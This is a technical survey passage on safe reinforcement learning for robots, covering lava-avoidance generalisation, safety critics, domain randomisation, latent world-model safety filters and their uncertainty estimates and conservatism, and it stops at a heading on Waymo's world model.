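*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tests whether an agent that has met a danger in training avoids the same danger in a new place. The agent moved around a five-by-five grid containing one goal and one cell of lava. It practised on a fixed set of layouts for a million attempts, then had a single attempt at each new layout. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, and stepping into the lava counted as a catastrophe.

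After practising on 1,000 layouts, an ordinary Q-learning agent still walked into lava in some new ones. When it failed to reach the goal, it often ended in the lava instead of running out of time. Averaging nine separately trained networks and adding a blocker trained on the agent's own accidents each made it enter the lava less often. With more than 100 practice layouts, however, the agent reached the goal less often with the blocker than without it, probably because of false alarms.

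Neither averaging nor majority voting helped significantly in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent jumps over pits of lava. Kenton and colleagues suspect that timing explains the difference from the grid. In the grid, the agent dies one step after its mistake, whereas in CoinRun a bad jump makes death unavoidable several steps before the agent lands. They also tested whether disagreement among five agents could warn a human in time. Disagreement helped predict a death one step ahead when the agents had practised on only ten levels, but it helped less over ten steps or after more practice. A warning one step before the agent lands in lava is too late, because the agent is already in mid-air.

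### A danger estimate for new tasks

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a separate network, called a safety critic, to estimate how likely an action is to end in failure. The agent first practises where failures are allowed. A label I(s) is 1 if state s is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. The critic learns to satisfy

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)],

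where s′ is the next state, a′ is the agent's next action, E is the average over both, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later failures count for less. The agent may take an action only if its Q is below a threshold. Nobody has to list the dangerous states in advance, because the designers only need to recognise a fall once it has happened.

The value of γ limits how early the critic can warn of a fall. With the default settings of γ = 0.7 and a threshold of 0.1, a fall certain to happen in six steps has a value of 0.7⁶, or about 0.12, so the critic blocks the action. If the fall is seven steps away, the value is 0.08 and the critic allows the action. If a robot needs more than six steps to save itself, the critic could therefore allow an action that makes the fall unavoidable.

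The critic's estimates also depend on what the agent does next. If the critic learned from an unskilled agent, it would rate even a careful action as dangerous, because that agent usually failed soon afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on attempts in which it was already blocking risky actions. During practice the agent favoured actions whose estimated risk was just below the threshold, because these were the most useful for training the critic.

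The agent then learned a harder task with the critic in place. A simulated walker could cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer route around them. It fell in about 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot that had practised at 0.3 metres per second learned to run at 0.4, and fell about 5% of the time, about a third as often as without the critic. A robot hand learning to turn a cube further than before dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but an unrestrained learner became better at turning it.

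The four-legged robot trained for 500,000 steps, in attempts of at most 500 steps each. If 5% of its attempts ended in a fall, it fell at least 50 times.

The paper proves that the risk stays below the threshold throughout the new task, but the proof assumes that practice covered every state and action the agent meets later. It also assumes that any action able to cause an immediate failure does so with a probability above the threshold. Like Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' minimum probability, this assumption rules out rare accidents.

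### A world model of many possible worlds

*Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent meant to behave like a driver in an unfamiliar rental car, who goes slowly and turns wide until she knows how the car responds. The agent practises in many versions of an environment (with cars of different widths, for example) without knowing which version it is in. An ensemble of world models trained on all the versions therefore predicts a range of outcomes for each action. In the new environment, the agent uses this range to plan and keeps updating the models.

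They compared two forms of caution. A reward-cautious planner judges each plan by the average of the worst half of its predicted outcomes. This is less extreme than Cohen and Hutter's pessimist, which judges a plan by the single worst model it considers. Suppose a tight turn scores 10 in nine out of ten predictions and −20 in the tenth, while a wide turn always scores 6. The tight turn averages 7, so an ordinary planner takes it. Its worst five outcomes average only 4, so the reward-cautious planner takes the wide turn. But if a successful tight turn scored 13, the worst five would average 6.4, and the reward-cautious planner would take the tight turn too.

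A catastrophe-cautious planner instead subtracts a penalty of 10,000 for every step at which any of the models predicts a catastrophe with a probability above 50%. The bonus for completing the turn was 100, so no reward could make up for a predicted crash. But a plan receives no penalty if all the models predict a 40% chance of catastrophe.

| Task | Range in practice | Hardest test | Catastrophes with the catastrophe-cautious planner |
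|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Pole length 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 | In nearly every attempt |
| Drive round a corner | Car width 0.05 to 0.1 | 0.2 | Fewer than with other methods, which left the road nearly every time |
| Rotate two balls in a robot hand | Ball size 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 | Fewer drops than with an ordinary planner |
| Run with one joint disabled | Several different joints | A new joint | Fewest of any method |

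The catastrophe-cautious planner generally did better than the reward-cautious one, which dropped the balls more often than a planner with no caution. With the longest poles, those of length 1.5 or more, the pole or the cart fell in nearly every attempt under either cautious planner, and caution only delayed the fall.

More caution did not always make the car safer. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the alarm level from 50% to 25%, the car often did not turn the corner, and it sometimes hit other edges of the road that it had never encountered during practice.

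### Safety inside the simulated range

Engineers who train robots in simulation now commonly use domain randomisation, which gives each simulated world different values for quantities that nobody knows exactly. *Isaac Lab* (2025), which describes a widely used kind of robot simulator, includes friction, mass and gravity among the physical quantities, and texture and lighting among the visual ones. *Unified Locomotion Transformer with Simultaneous Sim-to-Real Transfer for Quadrupeds* (2025) varies friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times its usual value, load from 0 to 5 kg, and control delay from 0 to 15 milliseconds for a four-legged robot.

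Simulator experiments can support a conditional guarantee that if a policy is safe in every simulated world, and the real world behaves like one of them, the policy is safe in reality. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) explains that randomisation can help when the real system is within or near the simulated variations, but provides no guarantee under arbitrary conditions.

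Suppose the delivery robot comes round a corner and sees the stairwell half a metre ahead. A robot braking from speed v stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is 9.81 m/s². If the usual μ is 0.5, the range above runs from 0.35 to 0.65. On the slipperiest simulated floor, the robot can stop within half a metre from any speed up to 1.85 metres per second. A policy rewarded for fast deliveries will learn to take the corner at exactly that speed, and the robot will never fall in simulation.

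Now a cleaner mops the floor and μ drops to 0.325, or 0.65 times its usual value. The robot needs 54 cm to stop, so its front wheels pass the top step. The friction is only just outside the range, but the robot falls every time the floor is this slippery, because training removed all the spare distance.

Extending the friction range down to 0.3 times the usual value would prevent this fall, but the robot would then have to take the corner at 1.21 metres per second, about a third slower, even on dry floors. *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes this as a general drawback of wide ranges and proposes letting the policy keep adapting to the real robot under safety constraints.

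Another option is to fit the range to real data. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that for uniform ranges, the known upper bound on the gap between simulation and reality grows as N³ log N, where N is the number of candidate simulators, partly because uniform ranges ignore recordings of the real system. But if all the recordings come from dry days, the fitted range will concentrate on dry floors.

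A real floor can also be dangerous even when it is inside the simulated range. Training often limits only the average rate of falls across all the simulated worlds. If the designers accept falls in 1% of them, the robot can move slightly faster and fall on the slipperiest 1% of floors, so it would fall every time in a real building with such a floor.

### Pessimism on real robots

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an agent trained with randomisation can break a safety limit even when every simulator is almost right. In a version of the paper's example, the agent may enter a costly state at most 51% of the time. Its highest-reward action leads there exactly 51% of the time in every simulator, but 52% of the time in reality. A safer action would keep the real rate at 51%, but no mixture of these simulators would teach the agent to choose it. Smaller simulator errors make the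 violation smaller but don't eliminate it.

Their remedy resembles the penalty that Yu and colleagues put on a learned world model's uncertainty. Training measures how much several simulators with different settings disagree about the next state, multiplies this by a weight λ, and adds it to the ordinary cost. The policy then avoids manoeuvres whose outcome depends heavily on unknowns, such as a hard turn on a floor of uncertain grip. If the penalty is at least as large as the effect of the gap between simulation and reality, the real average cost stays within the limit. Nobody can measure that gap in advance, so using disagreement in its place relies on the assumption that the real robot behaves much like the mixture of randomised simulators.

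As and colleagues tested policies on a remote-controlled race car and on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, with five trials per policy for the car and ten for the Go1. Policies trained with ordinary randomisation met the cost limits in simulation but far exceeded them on both machines. Policies trained with the penalty stayed within the limits on both, and the Go1 completed all its trials without falling.

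These limits applied to the average cost, so a robot could stay within them and still commit violations. The car's cost depended on its kinetic energy when it hit an obstacle, so gentle bumps added little. The Go1 incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range. The researchers also refined λ on the real machines, starting with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost came close to the limit. The first real run is therefore safe only if the initial guess for λ is large enough.

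*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) reports 500 real trials of a wheeled robot in a laboratory arranged like its simulator. The safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% in simulation to 99.2% in the laboratory, even though the task success rate fell from 98.3% to 90.0%. If the safety rate is a share of trials, about four of the 500 were unsafe.

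In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), a quadcopter had no obstacle incursions in about ten real flights, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 26%. When the researchers moved its control policy from the training simulator to a more realistic one, the average deepest incursion into an obstacle's space grew from 0.1 to 18.8 mm, and the worst was 97.1 mm. They suggest making obstacles larger during training to leave room for such errors.

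Task success is a poor guide to whether safety has transferred. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, warns that a robot may still place objects accurately while pressing too hard, or avoid collisions while losing the margin it needs to recover. Even task success can be hard to predict from simulation. Several methods in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) did well in simulation but not on real robots, while heavily randomised simulations often gave lower success rates than real robots achieved.

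### Testing a new policy on old data

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, make a safety argument that does not depend on the simulator. They keep an older, trusted policy running in the real environment and use its records to judge a new policy before it acts. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take a recorded action, the costs that follow count double, and if it is half as likely, they count half. These weights multiply over a series of actions. On average, the weighted costs equal those the new policy would have incurred.

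The new policy takes over only if an upper bound on this average is below the limit. The bound remains valid whenever the engineers stop collecting data, so they can check it after each batch. Later tests share a fixed allowance for error, so in the experiments the probability that any deployed policy would exceed the cost limit was at most 10%, however many updates followed. This guarantee holds even if the simulator is poor, but the candidate policies then need more real data to pass the test, or never pass it.

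The method can only reweight actions that the old policy sometimes takes. If the old policy never drives towards the stairwell, its records cannot show what would happen under a new policy that does. The proof excludes such policies by assuming a known upper limit on the weights.

A very low cost limit also takes a lot of data to confirm. Suppose a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and the limit on the expected cost is one in a million. By Tangri and Calliess's formula, a test at 95% confidence then needs at least about 6 million real runs on average, even if the old policy never has an accident. That is twice the number the rule of three gives, because of the way the test works.

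In tests of the method on three tasks with deliberately optimistic simulators, the deployed policies stayed within the limits. A standard method that learned directly in the target environment earned more reward but often exceeded the limits. The target environments were also simulated, so the method has yet to be tested on a real robot.

### Hazards the builders left out

Critics of this strategy point out that a hand-built simulator contains only the hazards its builders thought of. *Into My Arms* (2026) gives the example of a robot that moves a person from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulated wheelchair was fixed in place, so some policies learned to push hard against it while putting the person down, which would have tipped over a real wheelchair. Randomising the chair's weight or friction would not have exposed the problem, because the chair could not move in any simulation. The researchers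 noticed the behaviour and enlarged the chair's simulated outline, which kept the real robot from touching it.

As and colleagues ran into a similar limitation with their race car. Their training simulator left out the forces between the tyres and the ground. Widening the range of the throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 did not make up for this, and the policy still broke the safety limit in a simulator that included those forces.

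Pedestrians are harder to simulate than tyres. A builder can measure how a tyre grips the floor, but simulated pedestrians follow rules that somebody wrote, and those rules may omit things real pedestrians do, such as walking backwards while talking or stepping out to see what the robot is doing. A policy may learn to rely on simulated pedestrians always giving way, and testing it in the same simulator would not reveal this. More generally, Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that a simulated evaluation is of little use unless it is sufficiently independent of the system under test.

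Defenders can reply that different hazards have the same precursors, such as speed, height and loss of grip. Stopping distance and impact energy both grow with the square of speed, so a robot that has learned to halve its speed near simulated stairwells will also need a quarter of the distance to stop for a person, even if its simulator contained no people. The cautious car of Zhang and colleagues behaved in a similar way. When the car was wider than any used in training, it drove more slowly, took wider turns, and sometimes backed up to finish a turn instead of clipping the corner.

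*SafeLoop* (2026) uses shared precursors more directly. A learned predictor reduces the camera image to four kinds of risk information, and a component trained in simulation uses these to decide when a robot arm should return to an earlier safe position. This component worked unchanged on real robots that folded cloth, stacked cups and put a toy in a drawer. It reduced hazards by about 78% on average, with 25 attempts per task. But the risk predictor still needed real-world images in which someone had labelled the dangers.

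The reply is plausible for physical hazards, but the early experiments support only a weaker version of it. In the experiments by Kenton, Srinivasan, Zhang and their respective colleagues, agents faced the same kinds of catastrophe in the test as in practice, and only the layout, task or body changed. A stronger test would leave one kind of hazard out of practice, for example by training a robot around stairwells and walls and then counting its collisions with moving carts. Some of Kenton and colleagues' agents walked into familiar lava in an unfamiliar place, so good results on this stronger test seem unlikely.

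Avoiding one precursor can also bring an agent closer to another. In the pole-balancing task, the cautious agent kept the pole more upright by using more of the rail, which brought the cart closer to falling off the end. Similarly, slowing down is usually sensible in a corridor, but stopping a car on a railway crossing increases the danger.

Whether a lesson transfers also depends on what the robot can sense. If its depth camera measures the drop at an open floor panel as it does at a stairwell, a danger estimate learned at simulated stairs may well stop the robot in time. The camera measures no drop at the rotten floorboard, so simulated practice would help there only if the simulation, whether built by a person or generated by a video model, included boards that break and some sign that they are about to.

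## Robot experiments: safety filters built on learned world models

Some accidents are hard to simulate. When a robot lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, the result depends on how the plastic folds and how the sweets slide over one another, which engineers cannot easily write rules for. The robot can instead learn a world model of the bag from its own camera recordings. A safety filter then uses the model to estimate whether an action leads to a doomed state and, if so, substitutes a fallback action. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built such a filter for a real robot arm. They call it a latent safety filter because it works on the model's internal, or latent, state.

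### From camera images to a safety value

A neural network called an encoder compresses the camera images into a long list of numbers, the latent state z. The world model predicts the next latent state z′ from z and an action a. A failure classifier gives each latent state a score l(z), which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if it shows a failure, such as sweets on the table.

The classifier recognises a spill only once it has happened. To find the doomed states that come before it, Nakamura and colleagues compute a safety value V for each latent state:

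V(z) = min { l(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

The value V(z) of a state z is the lower of the state's own safety score and the best value the robot can reach from it in one step. V(z) is therefore the worst score the robot will ever get if it always takes the safest action. If V(z) is negative, the robot has already failed or can no longer avoid failing.

Suppose a spill scores −1 and every other state scores +1. Once the bag has tipped too far, every action leads to a spill, so that state's value is min(1, −1) = −1 even though nothing has fallen out yet. One step earlier, the robot can keep lifting, which leads to the tipped bag, or lower the bag, which leads to a state with a value of +1. The calculation uses the better action, so this earlier state has a value of +1 and is not doomed.

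This filter finds doomed states in much the same way as the programs that compute shields, but it uses a learned model's predictions instead of an engineer's list of possible outcomes. There are too many latent states to check one by one, so Nakamura and colleagues train one neural network to approximate V and another to choose the safest action. They train both on short rollouts that start from recorded images.

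On the robot, the filter checks each action before the arm carries it out. If the task policy proposes action a, the world model predicts z′, and

- the robot carries out a if V(z′) > ε;
- otherwise it takes the safest action the filter has found.

In theory ε could be zero, but a small positive value leaves a margin for error. The researchers used 0.3 on the real arm and ran the check 15 times a second.

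They also tested the filter in a simulation where a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one failed attempt, the safety value flagged the failure at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected it only at step 28, after they had fallen. Over 50 attempts, a red block fell in 20% with the filter and 36% without it. A safety critic like that of Srinivasan and colleagues lowered this to 22%, but only with a threshold so strict that the robot left 70% of its attempts unfinished.

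### What failure data the filter needs

For the real arm, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 attempts at handling a bag of Skittles. In 1,000 of them the arm moved at random, in 150 a person used it to lift the bag without spilling, and in another 150 the person spilled some sweets. The researchers labelled the images of spills by hand. From these failure data, the classifier learns what a spill looks like and the world model learns which movements cause one. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can only protect against outcomes that its world model can predict, so the model needs some unsafe data.

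The researchers tested the filter on a policy that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end, from demonstrations in which they had secretly sealed the opening. With an open bag, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. The filter reduced this to 4 of 15, and in three of those four runs only one sweet fell out. A better policy, which held the bag by the middle, lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not interfere with it.

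The filter still prevented spills when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or covered the table with a black cloth, but it failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the new bags but the world model could not predict how they would move. The same problem could arise when engineers train a model on harmless staged versions of a catastrophe. For example, a model trained on many falls of a light dummy down the stairs might still mispredict when a heavy robot will tip over.

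Gaps in the data can also make a filter too cautious. In a simulated driving task, the researchers trained a world model on recordings in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting filter treated every state that required a right turn as certain to end in failure, because the model had never learned that the car could turn right.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to decide in advance what counts as a failure. During training, any recorded image is treated as a possible failure. A user can later show the filter a picture of what to avoid, such as objects swept into the wrong part of a table, and the filter steers the robot away from states that resemble it. A building manager could presumably show such a filter a photograph of a robot at the bottom of the stairs, but the world model would have no basis for predicting which actions lead there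 if the recordings contained nothing similar.

### The car that jumps to safety

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a forbidden region, so the data contained no failures. When they used the model to roll out a path into that region, the predicted car suddenly jumped to a safe place outside it. A safety filter that relies on this rollout therefore rates the path as safe.

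Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, observed a similar tendency in a widely used type of world model. In four simulated control tasks, long rollouts drifted back towards situations common in the training data, even when the real system would have gone elsewhere. If all the training data are safe, this drift makes dangerous paths appear to end safely.

To counter this, Seo and colleagues count highly uncertain transitions as failures. They train a small ensemble of five or ten networks to predict the next latent state, and measure how much the networks disagree. Their measure, u, separates disagreement caused by missing data from randomness in the events themselves. If τ is the highest acceptable disagreement and κ is a positive constant, the safety score becomes

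min { l(z), κ(τ − u) }.

This quantity is negative if the classifier detects a failure or u exceeds τ. The recursion for V is unchanged, so the filter also keeps the robot out of states from which it could not avoid an uncertain transition. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the filter avoids the unknown without needing a description of the danger.

The ensemble has to judge the whole transition, including the action, because the car's state after the jump looks normal and only the way it got there is odd. When Seo and colleagues checked only whether the predicted state was familiar, their filter recognised just 56% of unsafe states.

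They have no examples of unfamiliar transitions, so they set τ by applying conformal prediction to familiar ones from recordings kept out of training. For the car, they choose τ so that, in at least 95% of new drives like the recorded ones, at least 95% of the steps stay below it. This limits false alarms but not missed dangers, as with failure detectors trained only on successes. The filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated τ, but only 43% when τ was 0.3 higher.

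When even the fallback action is too uncertain, Seo and colleagues say the robot should stop and ask for human help. This is useful only where stopping is safe.

### Tests with and without failures in the data

In the car task, after training on 1,000 safe drives and no failures, the filter correctly classified 93% of safe states and 95% of unsafe ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.94. When it chose the actions itself, about 97% of test drives stayed safe.

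The task suited the method because the forbidden region was the main thing missing from the recordings, so unfamiliar situations were nearly the same as dangerous ones. In a second task, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the middle of the field and could do so by driving into an area the recordings didn't cover, which was unfamiliar but harmless. The researchers used outside knowledge of the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, because the filter would otherwise have penalised a safe escape.

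The researchers used the second task to measure how much a few failures in the data help. With 1,000 expert drives that never came close to failing, a filter that relied only on known failures had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, no better than guessing. Counting uncertainty as failure raised it to 0.84. After they added ten random drives, so that 0.4% of the data showed a failure, the first filter reached 0.79 and the one that counted uncertainty reached 0.93. With 500 random drives, both reached 0.97.

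In the harder test, a simulated arm had to pluck the middle block from a stack of three so that the top block landed on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues tested a task policy trained by reinforcement learning and another trained by imitation. They also ran an even harder version with blocks of different sizes, weights and friction. The table shows how often each combination failed.

| Task policy and blocks | No filter | Safe-only data, uncertainty as failure | Known failures only | Known failures and uncertainty |
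|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, standard | 41% | 28% | 30% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning, varied | 52% | 46% | 49% | 22% |
| Imitation, standard | 44% | 38% | 51% | 15% |
| Imitation, varied | 58% | 53% | 62% | 31% |

With the standard blocks and the first policy, the filter using safe-only data prevented about a third of the failures. Knowing the failures but ignoring uncertainty worked about as well, since the gap of two percentage points is within chance for 1,000 attempts. With varied blocks, the safe-only filter prevented only about a tenth. Using both kinds of information worked best in every row, but part of the improvement came from attempts that timed out. With the imitation policy and standard blocks, 28% of attempts timed out, compared with 4% without a filter.

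Seo and colleagues conclude that successes alone are not enough in complex settings. The comparison is not quite even, because the safe-only filter learned from 1,500 recordings and the others from 3,000. But the difference between the car and the blocks makes sense, because a car enters a forbidden region by going somewhere new, while a block can fall after a movement that closely resembles hundreds of successful ones. The transition then looks familiar until the block is already slipping.

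The block experiment also tested the uncertainty penalty that Yu and colleagues introduced for offline reinforcement learning. A policy trained with such a penalty but no filter failed in 63% of attempts. Adding the filter reduced the failure rate to 26%, while a third of attempts ran out of time.

The researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which players pull blocks out of a wooden tower without making it collapse. They recorded 720 attempts: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. With the original filter, which used only the labelled failures, the tower still fell in 82% of replays. With a version that also treated uncertainty as failure, it fell in 8%.

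The Jenga experiment is good evidence that uncertainty can extend a filter's protection from the collapses in its data to similar ones. The tower can fall in many ways, and 90 examples cover few of them. But the model had already learned from those examples what a collapse looks like and roughly what causes one, and the tower was always arranged the same way. No Jenga filter was trained on the 480 successes alone, so the experiment does not show what a robot could do without any failures in its training data.

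### When the networks agree and are wrong

Counting uncertainty as failure works only if the model is uncertain where it is wrong. As with Kidambi and colleagues' detector, the networks may all make the same mistake. For example, if a wet floor looks dry to the camera, they would all predict the stopping distance for a dry floor.

In December 2026, Khan and Šiljak measured this effect in *Nothing to Disagree About*. They used a different type of world model, which takes its latent states from a ready-made image encoder, and a simulated task in which a round pusher moves a T-shaped block. When they made the floor slippery partway through a run, the error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its normal size, but disagreement among three networks fell to 0.77 times. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, compared with 5% of runs in which nothing changed.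 A change in lighting, which had no effect on how the block moved, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

The explanation they found is that the networks made little use of how the block had responded to earlier pushes. The networks received the pusher's speed as a number but had to work out the block's motion from the images. A change in friction shows up only in the block's response, so Khan and Šiljak doubt that a more varied ensemble would help. Their three networks had far less training than the published model they copied, but that model did not use the block's response either.

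Disagreement between the networks predicted the size of the error fairly well one step ahead, but it was almost useless over rollouts of up to 50 steps. Berger and colleagues explain that as a rollout drifts back to familiar situations, the networks can agree more and more while the prediction gets further from reality. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) criticises existing uncertainty estimates on similar grounds. It proposes a world model that learns from experience how uncertain each prediction is and accumulates that uncertainty along the rollout.

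### Becoming more careful after a wrong prediction

Khan and Šiljak also tested a simpler warning sign, the difference between what the model predicted and what the camera then showed. This difference roughly doubled on the slippery floor. A few months earlier, Cao and Bansal (2026) had built a safety filter based on the same warning sign in *When World Models Lie*.

After each step, their filter calculates the error

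e = ‖z − ẑ‖,

where ẑ is the latent state that the model predicted and z is the one the encoder computes from the new image. From recent errors it derives a radius q, and it then considers every latent state within that distance of the next prediction. The filter uses the lowest safety value among them instead of the value of the prediction itself. If errors exceed q too often, q grows, and if they rarely do, it shrinks. At the start of a run, before the filter has any errors to learn from, it uses the largest radius allowed.

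Suppose the latent state were just the robot's distance from the stairwell, and the filter took over whenever that distance could fall below 50 cm. The model predicts that the next action will leave the robot 60 cm away. If recent predictions were accurate to within 5 cm, the worst case is 55 cm and the robot may continue. If they were off by up to 15 cm, the worst case is 45 cm and the filter takes over.

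Cao and Bansal first demonstrated the filter on a simulated car. They trained its world model on 1,500 drives at normal speed, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. In the drive they describe, the ensemble measure of Seo and colleagues stayed below its threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The prediction error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time. The model had already learned about collisions with obstacles, so the test introduced only a new cause of collision.

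In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin, and missing the bin counted as a failure. The world model learned from 350 successful throws and 150 failed ones. The researchers then replayed recorded throws with four filters, in 480 runs total.

| Condition | What happened when the researchers replayed failed throws |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | All four filters prevented many of the failures |
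| A sudden jerk of the dustpan | Cao and Bansal's filter and that of Seo and colleagues prevented many; the other two prevented few |
| Camera images about two-thirds of a second late | Cao and Bansal's filter prevented twice as many as the next best |

A theorem limits how often the real error can exceed the radius, but the limit is weak at the settings used on the arm. It gives 75% confidence that, over a long run, the error exceeds the radius on at most 45% of steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs resemble the ones used for calibration. Cao and Bansal say their method offers no formal guarantee of safety.

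They also call the method reactive, because the filter can respond to an error only after the robot observes it. On a wet floor, the robot may still have room to slow down after it begins to slide and the error grows. But if the model represents an open stairwell as floor, every prediction is correct until the front wheels pass the top step, and by then it is too late to respond. The wide radius at the start of a run offers some protection, but it shrinks as the robot collects accurate predictions in the corridor, even though those predictions provide no evidence about the stairs.

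A filter can also prepare for bad outcomes before any error appears. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) gives the example of a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement can serve the egg neatly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula, and the robot cannot see the oil. An ordinary latent safety filter averages over such outcomes, whereas the paper's filter searches for the worst plausible outcome and chooses an action that is safe even then. On a real robot arm, this cut the failure rate from 44% to 13%.

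Seo and Bajcsy treat outcomes as plausible only if they are close to the range that the world model predicts, and they exclude any that are out-of-distribution. Otherwise the filter could predict a disaster after every action and never let the robot move. The method therefore helps against bad luck of a kind that the recordings contain, but not against a catastrophe that the model has never represented, because the rule that excludes absurd outcomes excludes that one too.

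### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

A cautious filter can keep a robot from finishing its task. Cao and Bansal also compared the filters on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the world model, the filter of Seo and colleagues had the fewest failures, but it classified so many situations as unfamiliar that the arm frequently stalled. The arm finished the task more often with Cao and Bansal's own filter.

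Some over-caution is unavoidable if the latent state leaves out information that the filter needs. Suppose a ball is rolling through a maze, and the latent state includes the ball's position and speed but not the block lying in its path. The filter receives the same latent state whether or not the block is there, so it can prevent a collision only by also rejecting a forward push when the path is clear.

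Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, turned this observation into a measurement. They sort recorded actions, each known to be safe or dangerous, into cells with similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. If 400 of 1,000 safe actions share a cell with a dangerous action, the overlap is 40%. This is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter making one decision per cell can refuse while still refusing every recorded dangerous action.

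An experiment in a simulated maze, with 3,000 episodes of random movement, compared three ways of building a safety filter. The first used the planner's world model unchanged. The second added safety labels to the world model's training. The third left the world model alone and trained a separate encoder only on safety labels. For a practical comparison, each filter also had a classifier that could make finer distinctions within a cell, with its threshold set to let through about 2% of dangerous actions.

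| | World model unchanged | Safety labels added to its training | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangers caused by the block that the filter accepted | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the goals, but the ball hit a wall in 37% of episodes and the block in 11%. The filter with a separate encoder reduced these collision rates to 6% and 1%, and the planner still reached 72% of the goals. The other two filters allowed few collisions, but in most episodes the ball never reached its goal.

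The unchanged world model's encoder had learned to summarise the camera images without the block, even though the block was visible in them. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter built on this model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter that used the separate safety encoder distinguished the scenes in 86% of pairs.

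The overlap depends on how finely the researchers divide the cells, and all the results come from one maze and one world model. The better encoder also learned from data in which about 17% of actions led to a collision. A robot with only safe data has no collision labels, so its designers could not train an encoder this way to keep the information that matters for safety.

The 2% limit can also mislead because it averages over every kind of danger in the data. The filter on the unchanged world model met the limit but let through 15% of the dangers that the block caused, because it was good at avoiding walls, which were far more common. If stairwells make up less than 2% of the dangerous actions in a robot's data, a filter could meet the same limit and still let the robot drive into every stairwell.

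## Deployed systems: hazard knowledge from web video and text, and the record so far

An office robot may never record anyone falling down a stairwell, but people have posted many videos of such falls, and hospitals keep written reports of the injuries. A model trained on material like this may represent hazards missing from the robot's own data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, uses such a model to generate driving scenes, and Google DeepMind has used one to look for dangerous behaviour in robots. Waymo's cars have also driven enough miles to leave a public record of crashes, near misses and recalls.

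### What web data add

A world model that predicts a drop at the stairwell and one that predicts more floor fit the data from safe trips along the corridors equally well. If the same network also learns from videos of stairs, its training data include people and objects going over an edge. A model that expects more floor gives those scenes a low probability, so training favours the model that predicts a drop, even though the robot's own data contain no drops.

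Most web videos come without a record of actions. A clip of a car sliding into floodwater doesn't include the angle of the steering wheel or the pressure on the brakes. Engineers therefore train the model in two stages. It first learns how scenes look and change from a large, general collection of videos, then learns how the view changes after each of the machine's actions from the company's own recordings. To predict what braking does in a flood, the model has to combine what it learned about floods from the web videos with what it learned about braking from the company's recordings. There may be no example of braking in a flood in either collection.

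People are also more likely to post a spectacular accident than a clip of a wet floor where nobody slipped. A model trained on their videos may accurately predict what a fall looks like but not how often falls happen.

Written reports have different gaps. Hospital staff may record that someone fell off a chair while reaching for a shelf, but not how far the chair tilted before it slipped. That is enough to learn that standing on chairs is risky, but not to calculate when a particular robot will tip over.

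### The Waymo World Model

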